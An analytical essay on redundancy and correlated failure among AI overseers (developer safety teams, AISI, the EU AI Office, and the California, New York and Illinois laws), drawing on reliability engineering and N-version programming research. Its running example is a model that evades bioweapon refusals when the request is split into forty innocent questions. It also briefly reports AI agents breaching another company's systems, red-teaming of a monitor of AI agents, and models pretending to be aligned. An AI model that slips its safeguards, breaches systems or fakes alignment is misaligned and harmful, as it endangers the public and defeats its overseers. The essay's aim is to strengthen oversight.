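# Institutional redundancy and correlated failure in layered AI governance

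## What does it mean to have several layers of AI oversight?

Layered oversight means that several bodies examine the same AI developer or the same system for danger. At the companies that build the most capable systems, internal safety staff test a new system first. Outside organisations may test it next, and government institutes in Britain and the United States may examine it before release. The European Union can open an investigation, and three American states have passed laws that require reports. The idea is older than AI: engineers have fitted aircraft and power stations with backup safeguards for decades, and have learned that the backups sometimes fail together.

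Suppose a large American developer trains a model that refuses any direct request for help with making a dangerous virus. Nobody knows yet that a patient user who breaks the project into forty innocent-looking laboratory questions will get expert answers to all of them.

The developer's safety team tests the model first, with the best access and the most time. The team asks the dangerous question whole, the model refuses, and the team records a pass. An outside evaluator then gets the model for two weeks and tries some cleverer phrasings, but not the forty questions. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gets a copy because the developer chose to send one, and runs tests much like the safety team's. Officials in Washington also get early access, but they test for hacking and don't ask about viruses. The EU's AI Office has a file on the model, which records that the developer tested for biological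 risk and found little. On release day, California's emergency office can read a summary of the same result on the company's website. New York and Illinois will require similar documents from January 2027, and from 2028 Illinois law will require the developer to hire an auditor to check whether it followed its own written safety procedures. The developer did follow them, but the model now on sale still answers the forty questions.

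Six bodies had dealt with this model by the day of its release, but only three had asked it any questions about viruses. The other three tested for something else or relied on what the developer had written.

### Misses, false alarms and spare overseers

An *overseer* is any body, inside or outside government, that examines AI developers or their systems for danger. Each overseer, together with its access and powers, forms one *layer*.

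A *miss* is a real danger that an overseer fails to detect or report. The definition includes reporting because an evaluator who discovers the forty-question trick but keeps quiet because of a confidentiality clause leaves the public no safer than before. A *false alarm* is a warning or refusal about something that was safe. The two errors trade off. An overseer that objected to every model would never miss a danger, but developers would soon stop listening to it.

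*Redundancy* here means having more overseers for a task than it would need if each of them always worked. The word doesn't imply waste, as it often does in ordinary speech, because the extra overseers are like a spare tyre, which is worth carrying even though most journeys don't require it.

Two overseers *duplicate* each other when they do the same task, as the developer's team and AISI did when both asked the same model about viruses. They *overlap* when they share only part of a task. The EU's AI Office and California's emergency office both receive a developer's account of its risks, but only the AI Office can then have the model tested. The number of overseers is therefore a poor guide to the number of checks on any particular danger. In the imagined case, four bodies would have tested whether the model could break into a bank's computers, three would have tested it on viruses, and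 none would have tested for a danger that no overseer had thought to look for.

### The overseers and their powers

As of 5 December 2026 the layers stood as follows.

| Overseer or law | What it may demand | Can it block a release? | Already in force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own safety teams | Whatever the company lets them see | Only if the company's leaders agree | Yes: since 1 January 2026 California has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework |
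| Third-party evaluators | Nothing by right; developers grant access | No | Mostly voluntary; an EU code commits its signatories to outside evaluation |
| AISI (Britain) | Nothing by right | No | Voluntary testing only |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US) | Nothing by right | No | Voluntary testing only |
| White House framework (US) | Nothing by right; developers may offer up to 30 days' early access | No | Final since August 2026, but voluntary and unpublished when last reported in September |
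| EU AI Office | Documents, access to the model and its source code, corrective measures | No approval step before release, but the European Commission can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall | Yes: duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework, report at release, regular summaries of risk from internal use, incident reports within 15 days | No | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
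| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement | Not on safety grounds | No: starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same as New York, plus an annual independent audit | Not on safety grounds | No: starts 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

The European Commission is the only public body discussed here that can take a model off the market. Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, it may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Providers that breach their duties under the Act can be fined. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which for Google's parent Alphabet would exceed €9 billion. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that does this work,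 can also demand documents and appoint independent experts to evaluate a model.

These rules do not require developers to wait for EU approval before a release. The European Commission explains in its guidance that providers have had to assess and reduce the gravest risks since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties a year later, but it will probably be gentle at first. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and uses its formal powers if those fail. Christoph doubts that the office has enough people. The unit that supervises the most capable models is small, and even fewer independent experts are qualified to test them.

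Britain has more testing expertise than legal power. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) states plainly that AISI is not a regulator. Developers cooperate with it voluntarily, which guarantees neither access to a model before release nor any action when AISI and the company disagree about the model's safety. The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of a legal right of access to models, of mandatory incident reporting and of any power to halt a deployment. In the imagined case, AISI could have discovered the forty-question trick and the developer could still have released the model.

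The American federal layers are also voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests models under agreements that developers choose to enter. A second channel began with an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order gives the government up to 30 days with a model before its release to "trusted partners", a selected group of early users. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) describes the period slightly differently, as coming before the model's broader release. Taft also quotes a clause that says the order must not be read as authorizing compulsory licensing or preclearance.

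The order is about hacking. It calls for a classified set of tests of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* explains. The White House finished the resulting framework by its 1 August deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) linked the timing to a recent episode in which rogue AI agents had breached companies. But *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. As of 10 September, the White House had still not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.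 An outsider counting the checks on a given danger therefore cannot say with much confidence what this layer covers.

Third-party evaluators, which test AI systems or safety practices from outside both developers and government, also depend on invitations. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) collects the wording of the big developers' policies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside testing "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible". The EU's code of practice is firmer because it commits signatories to having qualified independent evaluators test their models, but signing is optional, and Meta has not signed.

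In most outside testing, the evaluator sends questions to a model over a connection that the developer provides and cannot see how the company uses the model internally. Some evaluators, however, have had closer access. In March 2026 a staff member of METR, an evaluation group, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent six days inside OpenAI after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the investigators could not question the model involved. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised evaluators access like that of an employee. Even with such access, an evaluator who finds a danger has no veto and can only report it and hope that the developer acts.

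### What the state laws add

The three state laws rest on an approach that a Carnegie Endowment group led by Scott Singer and including Ziosi (2026) calls "trust but verify" in a paper of that title. The company designs and discloses its own precautions, and public bodies check its claims. California's law, SB 53, came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, with a starting date of 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The enacted text (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

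A developer of that size must publish and follow a framework, a written account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments for each new model, before or at release. The state may therefore learn of a model's risks on the day the public gets the model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, the developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

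California, New York and Illinois all define a "catastrophic" risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The imagined virus model easily fits this definition, but harm that built up slowly over thousands of small incidents would fall outside it.

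New York and Illinois add a disclosure requirement that resembles a licence. From January 2027, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a covered model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists company names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the act does not let officials reject it because a model looks dangerous. Developers that fail to file face a penalty of $1,000 a day. New York's new office within its Department of Financial Services can also write further rules, and the act lets it consider additional reporting requirements. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) highlights this power, which could matter more over time.

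The penalties are small compared with Europe's. New York's legislature cut the maximum fines to a tenth of what they were, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The maximum is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, close to California's cap of $1 million per violation. Even for the smallest company subject to the heavier duties, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

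Illinois goes furthest with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require an annual independent audit of large AI developers. Part of the act takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin only in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises and may restrict note-taking.

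The auditor must determine whether the developer complied with the act, including the duty to follow its own framework. This is a different task from testing a model. A sharp auditor might wonder why the safety team never tried splitting a dangerous question into parts, but could certify the company without raising the issue. The Illinois audit therefore overlaps with the work of the safety team and AISI but duplicates very little of it. It adds a real check on whether the developer kept its promises, but only a weak check on whether those promises were adequate.

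### The Swiss cheese picture

Defenders of overlap among these overseers argue that when one misses a danger, another has a fair chance of catching it. Critics say the overseers are repeating a single check, because they ask the same questions and read the same documents, and so miss the same dangers.

A famous illustration of the defenders' view comes from James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents in aviation, medicine and nuclear power. He compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese in a row, where each slice is a safeguard and each hole is a weakness in it. If a hazard gets through a hole in the first slice, a later slice will usually stop it, and an accident happens only when holes in every slice line up. On this view, it hardly matters that no single AI overseer is very good, as long as there are enough of them.

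How much protection extra layers of oversight add depends on whether the overseers miss the same models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three overseers each miss one dangerous model in ten. If their failures are independent, all three miss the same model one time in a thousand. If they all miss the same models, one dangerous model in ten still gets past all three, just as it would with a single overseer.

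The picture doesn't show which of these cases holds, and people who use it to justify another layer tend to assume the first. The imagined virus model was closer to the second, because the safety team and AISI both asked the dangerous question in one piece. Reason traced many holes to what he called latent conditions, which are decisions that designers and managers make long before an accident. One such decision can open a hole in several slices at once.

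## When does a second overseer make a missed danger less likely?

The best-known argument for duplication in government is in Martin Landau's 1969 article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. Landau, an American political scientist, opens with a flight he took on which something went wrong with the rudder soon after take-off. The pilot compensated by using other features of the aircraft and landed safely. Landau wrote that an airliner is "a very redundant system" and that this makes it both reliable and adaptable.

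In government, administrators believed that duplication and overlap waste money, a view Landau later called a "cardinal doctrine" of their field. He replied that legislators might sensibly give one job to several separate agencies, so that at least one would succeed if the others failed. His examples included defence departments, intelligence services and anti-poverty programmes. He didn't think duplication always works, but he thought unreliable agencies could together form an administration more reliable than any one of them. Doran, in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (2011), found that most scholars still agreed with the administrators.

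### A test on buses and trains

Jonathan Bendor, one of Landau's students, looked for evidence in city transport. His *Redundancy in Public Transit* (1980) compared three American regions, and he developed the work into a 1985 book, *Parallel Systems*.

*Coordination Without Hierarchy* (Chisholm 1992) describes some thirty-five organisations that ran buses, trains, cable cars and ferries in the San Francisco Bay Area. Most were public agencies that behaved almost like competing firms. Critics called this duplication chaotic, and a state senator drafted a bill to merge the area's seventeen transit systems into three or four. In Los Angeles, similar complaints about duplicated effort helped a merger bill pass the state assembly by 65 votes to none.

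Bendor found that the Bay Area's overlapping bus and rail services were more reliable together than either was alone. Two long strikes stopped the buses, and mechanical faults and labour disputes disrupted the trains. But the two agencies were almost completely independent, so trouble at one did not spread to the other. The combined reliability is not very surprising, because a traveller with two services will do at least as well as a traveller with one unless the services make each other less reliable, and Bendor showed that these did not.

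Washington, D.C., where one organisation ran both buses and trains, was harder to reconcile with Landau's argument for redundancy. Its service was more reliable than Bendor had expected, largely because its engineers had chosen a conservative design. Evidently, a well-built single system can do without some of the protection a backup would give. But Washington's managers neglected the old and ailing bus network.

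Bendor studied organisations that competed to plan transport in Minneapolis–St. Paul. He hypothesised that rival planners would search harder for alternatives than a single planner would. This benefit is different from having a backup, such as a spare bus when the train breaks down. The same distinction applies to AI. An evaluator that repeats the developer's virus test may catch a slip in the first test, but someone would have to think of a new test to discover the forty-question trick.

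Passengers can see when a train hasn't come, and they take the bus instead. But when an overseer misses a danger, it reports that all is well, so nobody knows to turn to the backup. A second overseer therefore has to examine the systems that the first one passed, rather than wait for the first to break down.

### The arithmetic and its assumptions

Landau put the argument in numbers in a 1973 passage that Doran quotes. If a system fails one time in 100, two such systems fail together one time in 10,000, and three one time in a million, provided that their failures are statistically independent.

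The same calculation gave the earlier figure of one in a thousand for three independent overseers with an invented miss rate of 0.1. Out of 1,000 dangerous models, the first overseer misses 100, the second misses 10 of those 100, and the third misses 1 of those 10. In general, if *n* independent overseers each have a miss rate of *m*, the chance that they all miss a dangerous model is *m* to the power *n*.

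Even in this ideal case, the gains shrink quickly. The second overseer catches 90 models that would otherwise have got through, while the third catches only 9.

One of the calculation's three assumptions is independence, meaning that the second overseer must be as good at catching the models the first one missed as it is at catching any others. Doran gives an example from welfare policy. The legal scholars Nancy Staudt and David Weisbach argued that a poor family who missed out on one kind of federal help might still get another through the tax system. They warned that this works only if the Treasury's failures are unrelated to those of the department that runs the other programme.

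Real overseers will rarely be fully independent, but as Bendor argued in his book, backups don't have to be to improve reliability. The chance that both overseers miss a danger is the first one's miss rate multiplied by the second's miss rate on the dangers that the first missed. If the second catches half of those, the number of missed dangers falls by half, though correlated misses make the gain smaller than multiplying the two overall miss rates would suggest. A mediocre evaluator with unusual methods could therefore catch more of the remaining dangers than an excellent one that repeats the developer's tests.

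Military planners face a similar choice between backups that are alike and backups that differ. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, give military communications as an example of useful identical backups, since a message needs to arrive by only one route. They contrast this with America's nuclear bombers, submarines and land-based missiles, which could each do enormous damage but worked in different ways. One general thought two missiles of the 1950s, the Air Force's Thor and the Army's Jupiter, were "about as alike as the Ford and the Chevrolet". Blanken and Lepore criticise these two programmes as a case of agencies expanding at public expense.

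One discovery of the forty-question trick would be enough, just as one working cable is enough for the communications network. But a second identical cable helps because an explosion may cut only one of them, while repeating the same test on the same model will usually produce the same answer.

The multiplication also assumes that each overseer's miss rate stays at 0.1 however many others join, but an overseer may work less hard when it expects others to do the job. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, objects that earlier studies left out this possibility because they took the behaviour of agencies as given.

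The last assumption is that somebody will act on the warning. The pilot in Landau's aircraft could steer with the spare controls, but most AI overseers can only report what they find. The arithmetic gives the chance that at least one overseer notices a danger. This equals the chance of stopping it only if any single overseer's objection is enough to prevent release.

### Two kinds of error at NASA

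If any overseer can block a release, any of them can also block a safe system by mistake. Landau was mainly concerned with the risk that a job would not get done. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) extended Landau's theory to cover type I and type II errors, which for an overseer are false alarms and misses.

Adding a second official to a rocket launch decision makes one kind of error less likely and another more likely. If both officials must sign, either can stop an unsafe launch, but either can also delay a safe one by mistake. If one signature is enough, a single over-cautious official cannot delay a safe launch, but a single careless one can approve an unsafe launch. Doran accordingly lists Heimann among the scholars who doubt that parallel backups are enough to make a public programme as reliable as possible.

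Heimann applied his theory to NASA's behaviour before and after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had advised against launching because cold weather might stop the rubber seals in the boosters' joints from working. Each joint had a backup seal, but it was exposed to the same cold. NASA officials challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers reversed it, and the launch went ahead. The engineers had found and reported the danger, but they could not stop the launch.

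NASA then flew no shuttles for 32 months. This ruled out a second disaster during that time, but NASA also gave up any flights that would have been safe. The case suits Heimann's theory because an agency can err by launching when it is unsafe or by not launching when it is safe, and one that has just suffered badly from one error has good reason to accept more of the other.

In ordinary times, agencies are often under pressure to go ahead. Heimann writes in *Acceptable Risks* (1998) that political superiors tell agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration not to hold back important technologies. An internal safety office may also be easy to lose. NASA had an office for reliability and quality in the early 1960s, according to CAIB, the board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The human spaceflight programme paid for it, and by 1963 the office had disappeared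 from NASA's organisation charts.

### Three rules for three overseers

How much each error matters depends on the rule for combining the overseers' verdicts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three independent overseers each miss a dangerous system with probability 0.1 and raise a false alarm about a safe one with probability 0.05.

| Rule | Dangerous systems released | Safe systems blocked |
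|---|---|---|
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| One approval is enough | 27.1% | About 0.01% |
| No overseer can block | 100%, unless the developer chooses to stop | 0%, unless the developer chooses to stop |

When all three overseers must approve a system, a dangerous one gets through only if all three miss the danger, which happens 0.1% of the time. But the chance that all three approve a safe system is only 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 85.7%, so they block the other 14.3% of safe systems.

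When one approval is enough, adding overseers instead makes a catastrophic release more likely. The overseers stop a dangerous system only if all three catch it, and the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%. The remaining 27.1% go on sale, nearly three times as many as a single overseer would let through. The overseers rarely block a safe system, because all three would have to raise a false alarm, which happens about once in 8,000 times.

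A majority vote among three overseers would let through fewer dangerous systems and block fewer safe ones than a single overseer would. If two of the three had to object to block a release, 2.8% of dangerous systems would get through and the overseers would block 0.7% of safe ones. However, AI overseers do not vote together on releases.

If every overseer has a veto, the number of safe systems blocked for each extra dangerous one stopped rises steeply as overseers are added. In a group of 1,000 systems, 10 of them dangerous, one overseer stops 9 of the 10 and blocks about 50 safe systems. A second stops 0.9 more dangerous systems on average and blocks another 47 safe ones, or about 52 for each extra dangerous system stopped. With a third overseer, that ratio is close to 500. Whether that is too many depends on the harm. Delaying 500 safe chatbots would not be justified to stop one that gives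 bad tax advice, but perhaps would be to stop a system that could help start a pandemic. It also depends on how long a false alarm lasts, since a developer that can answer the objection and try again within a week loses much less than one that must abandon its model.

This trade-off arises in few of the current AI layers, because most follow the third rule. AISI, its American counterpart, the third-party evaluators, the White House framework and the three state laws all leave the release decision to the developer. A safety team inside the company can veto a release only as long as the company's leaders choose to respect the veto.

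The European Commission comes closest to the first rule, because it can act against a model whatever other overseers have concluded. But it would normally object only after release, and if it does nothing, the model stays on sale. No AI law discussed here adopts the second rule. A developer could create something like it by hiring several evaluators and publishing only the most favourable report.

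Where overseers can only warn, the value of adding more of them depends heavily on why developers ignore warnings. Suppose a developer heeds warnings about half of its dangerous models and releases the other half regardless, perhaps because a rival is about to launch. One overseer with a miss rate of 0.1 then prevents 45% of dangerous releases, and three independent overseers prevent just under 50%. If each warning instead has its own even chance of changing the developer's mind, three overseers prevent about 83%. A single overseer with a veto would prevent 90%, more than three that can only warn would prevent in either case.

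## What happens when overseers share a cause of failure?

Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one cause makes several safeguards fail, as the cold threatened to do to both seals in Challenger's booster joints. Nuclear engineers worry about these failures because a reactor's safety depends on backup pumps, valves and generators. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) reported that most recent safety studies of nuclear plants had found that common causes added significantly to the risk of damage to the reactor core.

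The guide builds on *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1988), a handbook that contractors wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the electricity industry. The handbook separates the *root cause*, which makes a safeguard fail, from the *coupling mechanism*, which exposes several safeguards to that cause. If damp air can ruin two pumps in the same room, the damp is the root cause and the shared room is the coupling mechanism. An engineer can protect against the root cause by buying pumps that tolerate damp, or remove the coupling mechanism by moving one pump to another room.

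In one of the handbook's real cases, which is closer to AI oversight, an American nuclear station's emergency cooling system failed when it was needed, even though it had duplicate sets of pumps and valves. The designers had given every set valve motors too weak to open the valves against the pressure from the pumps, and the routine tests could not reveal the problem. The safety team and AISI shared a weakness of this kind in the imagined virus case, since neither tried splitting the dangerous question.

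### The beta factor

The simplest way to calculate the effect of a shared cause uses the *beta factor*, written β. It is the share of a safeguard's failures that come from a cause striking all the safeguards at once. If each of *n* overseers misses a danger with probability *q*, then

P(all *n* miss) ≈ β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)^*n*

The first term is the chance that the shared cause occurs, which makes every overseer miss the danger no matter how many there are. The second term is the chance that they all miss it for separate reasons, which shrinks quickly as the number of overseers grows.

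Suppose, with invented numbers, that *q* and β are both 0.1. Each overseer then misses 100 of 1,000 dangerous models, 10 because of the shared cause and 90 because of its own mistakes. Three overseers all miss the same 10, plus on average fewer than one of the others, so 1.07% of dangerous models get past all three. That is more than ten times the 0.1% expected if their failures were independent. Adding a fourth overseer lowers the rate only to 1.01%, while halving β with three overseers lowers it to 0.59%.

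The general lesson for NASA's engineers in Jones (2025), *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, is that no number of backups can make total failure less likely than the common cause. He estimates that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures, and finds that adding more than two or three identical units usually helps little.

The figure of a tenth is for equipment, and it varies between types of equipment. In the nuclear records that the NRC handbook summarises, common causes accounted for 11 of 72 events involving the breakers that shut down a reactor, but only 5 of 255 involving one type of backup water pump. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI overseers, but it could be far higher than a tenth for those that repeat each other's tests.

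The formula also implies that when overseers adopt the same better method, they can jointly miss more dangerous models. Suppose three overseers adopt the same improved tests, which halve each one's miss rate to 0.05 but leave half of the remaining misses with a common cause. The proportion of dangerous models that all three miss would rise from 1.07% to 2.5%. The shared tests would reduce joint misses only if β, the fraction of each overseer's misses that have a common cause, stayed below about 0.2.

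The beta factor is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always makes every overseer fail. A bad set of test questions might mislead three overseers but not a fourth. According to the NRC handbook, the formula is reasonably accurate for up to three or four backups and too pessimistic beyond that.

### Dangers that are harder for everyone

Overseers can miss the same dangers even if they share no tests, staff or documents, because some dangers are harder for everyone to detect. Similarly, two students who have never met are both likely to get the hardest exam question wrong.

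Eckhardt and Lee (1985) expressed this idea mathematically at NASA in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They studied *N-version programming*, in which several teams each write their own program for the same job, and the computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. Engineers hoped that the teams would make different mistakes.

Eckhardt and Lee gave each input to the programs a number, θ, which is the proportion of all the programmers who might have done the job whose programs would fail on it. For overseers, θ is the chance that one picked at random from those who might have done the job would miss a particular danger. Two overseers picked separately both miss that danger with probability θ². Averaged over all dangers, the chance that both miss is

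E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E stands for an average, and Var(θ), the variance, measures how much the difficulty differs from one danger to another. The first term on the right is the value we would get if the overseers' failures were independent. The variance is positive unless every danger is equally hard to find, so overseers picked in this way will miss dangers together more often than they would by chance, even if they have never spoken.

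Two overseers can miss the same danger more often than their separate failure rates would suggest, even if neither influences the other. Eckhardt and Lee explain this with two coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time, not the 25% that multiplying their overall rates would give. When one coin lands tails, the second condition is slightly more likely to hold, so the other coin is slightly more likely to have landed tails too. Similarly, when one overseer misses a danger, that danger was probably a hard one, so the other overseer is more likely to have missed it too.

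The effect can be large. Suppose 90% of dangers are easy, and an overseer has a 5% chance of missing each one. The other 10% are hard, and an overseer has a 55% chance of missing each one. The average miss rate is still 10%. Out of 1,000 dangers, the first overseer misses 45 easy ones and 55 hard ones. Of these, the second misses about 2 easy ones and 30 hard ones. After the third, about 17 dangers remain, or 1.7% of the original 1,000, and nearly all are hard. The table compares this case with the earlier ones. A single overseer misses 10% in every column.

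| Number of overseers | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a shared cause (β = 0.1) | All miss, if some dangers are harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% | 3.25% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 1.68% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 0.92% |
| 10 | Almost 0% | 1.00% | 0.03% |

When overseers share a cause of failure, the fourth adds almost nothing. When dangers are instead hard to find, the fourth still catches nearly half of what the first three miss, and a tenth would still help. Each overseer in the example has a 45% chance of finding even a hard danger. If nobody in the field had thought of splitting a question into forty parts, every overseer would miss that danger (θ = 1), and ten would be no better than one.

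### Choosing overseers with different blind spots

Eckhardt and Lee's model draws every overseer from the same pool. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to teams that use deliberately different methods. Each method then has its own difficulties, so that a danger can be hard for method A and easy for method B. The chance that both miss becomes

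E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term is the covariance, which is positive if the same dangers tend to be hard for both methods. It can also be zero or, unlike a variance, negative. It is negative if the dangers that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then does better than independent overseers would.

Suppose, as before, that each of two overseers misses 55% of the dangers it finds hard to detect and 5% of the rest, but that each finds a different tenth of dangers hard. Then 0.75% of dangers would get past both, compared with 3.25% if they found the same tenth hard. According to the table, this pair would also do better than four overseers who all found the same dangers hard.

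It is hard to put real numbers into these models. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that measuring θ for even one input would take many independently written programs. Similarly, estimating how hard the forty-question trick is to find would require many separate evaluators to examine the same AI model. The mathematical models are more useful as a reason to ask how well any proposed overseer would do on the dangers that existing overseers find hard.

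### Twenty-seven programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of whether separate teams make mistakes independently. Students wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. All the students worked from the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to clear of ambiguities, and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

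Each program first had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and checked the results against a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, and eight failed together on two tests. Given the programs' individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 tests if the failures had been independent. The test statistic was about 100, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

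About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie in a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The common faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so sharing a classroom doesn't explain them. Even the student with the most experience of this kind of programming made several of the same mistakes as others.

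Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of describing the experiment inaccurately. It is fair to object that the programs were short and mostly written by people with less than a year's experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson didn't know whether the result would extend to other programs.

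Redundancy still helped on average in the experiment. Littlewood and colleagues report that when the researchers combined the programs in threes and let the majority decide, the average trio was about ten times more reliable than the average single program. But some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs. A government choosing AI overseers gets one particular set, so it cannot count on the average improvement.

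Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) studied the faults further and concluded that minor changes in the programmers' working environment would do little to reduce correlated failures. This suggests that having different offices and managers may not be enough to make two AI evaluators find different dangers. The question has become practical again because language models can now produce extra versions of a program with little effort. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes people experimenting with many implementations of one specification.

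### Seven ways of making a model safe

In AI, the closest thing to a survey of shared weaknesses covers alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make models behave well. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) considered seven conditions that might make a technique fail and judged which of seven techniques each condition would threaten.

Three of the techniques require few extra resources and fit easily into current training. In the first, people rate a model's answers and training rewards the ones they prefer. In the second, another AI does much of the rating, and in the third, a weaker system supervises a stronger one. Dung and Mai judged that five of the seven conditions threaten all three techniques. One such condition is that a model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned. Another is that a task's answers are hardly easier to check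 than to produce. A developer that used all three techniques would therefore have fewer than three independent protections.

Other combinations looked better. One pairs *debate*, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, with *representation engineering*, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal patterns of activity. The only condition Dung and Mai found that clearly threatens both is that a model may draw dangerous lessons from its safety training and apply them in new situations. That condition threatens six of the seven techniques.

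These 49 verdicts are the authors' judgements, from an analysis they call exploratory. They counted a condition against a technique if it created a "non-negligible" chance of failure, so two techniques can get the same mark even if one would fail rarely and the other nearly always. Three verdicts differ between the table and the text. The analysis also leaves out safety evaluations, so it gives no direct estimate of how often overseers miss the same danger. But a similar grid of overseers against possible causes of a miss would be easy to draw up and would show where to look first.

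### A nuclear procedure for AI oversight

The NRC handbook goes further than a grid by giving a four-stage procedure that produces a number. Analysts could apply it to AI oversight, and the imagined virus model shows roughly how.

Analysts would begin by drawing the *failure logic*, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident. Here, the accident is that the public gets a model that answers the forty questions. This happens if every overseer misses the danger, or if at least one reports it and the developer releases the model anyway. The first case requires only three misses, by the safety team, the outside evaluator and AISI, because the other three bodies made no virus tests of their own. Two of those three relied on the developer's account. The handbook advises analysts to draw such direct dependencies explicitly wherever they can, and to use the beta factor only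 for the remaining dependencies.

In the second stage, analysts group safeguards that a single cause could defeat. The handbook suggests comparing attributes such as each component's manufacturer, location and testing procedures. For AI overseers, analysts might compare where their test questions come from, what access they have, who trained their staff and which dangers they look for. The handbook allows analysts to treat different types of equipment as independent in general, but warns them to check for identical parts inside. Similarly, two AI evaluators with quite different procedures could still draw on the same bank of questions about viruses.

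Which overseers belong in the same group depends on the cause of failure. If the cause is a faulty set of questions, the safety team and AISI belong together, but the outside evaluator is separate because it wrote its own questions. If the cause is that nobody thought of splitting the question up, all three belong in one group.

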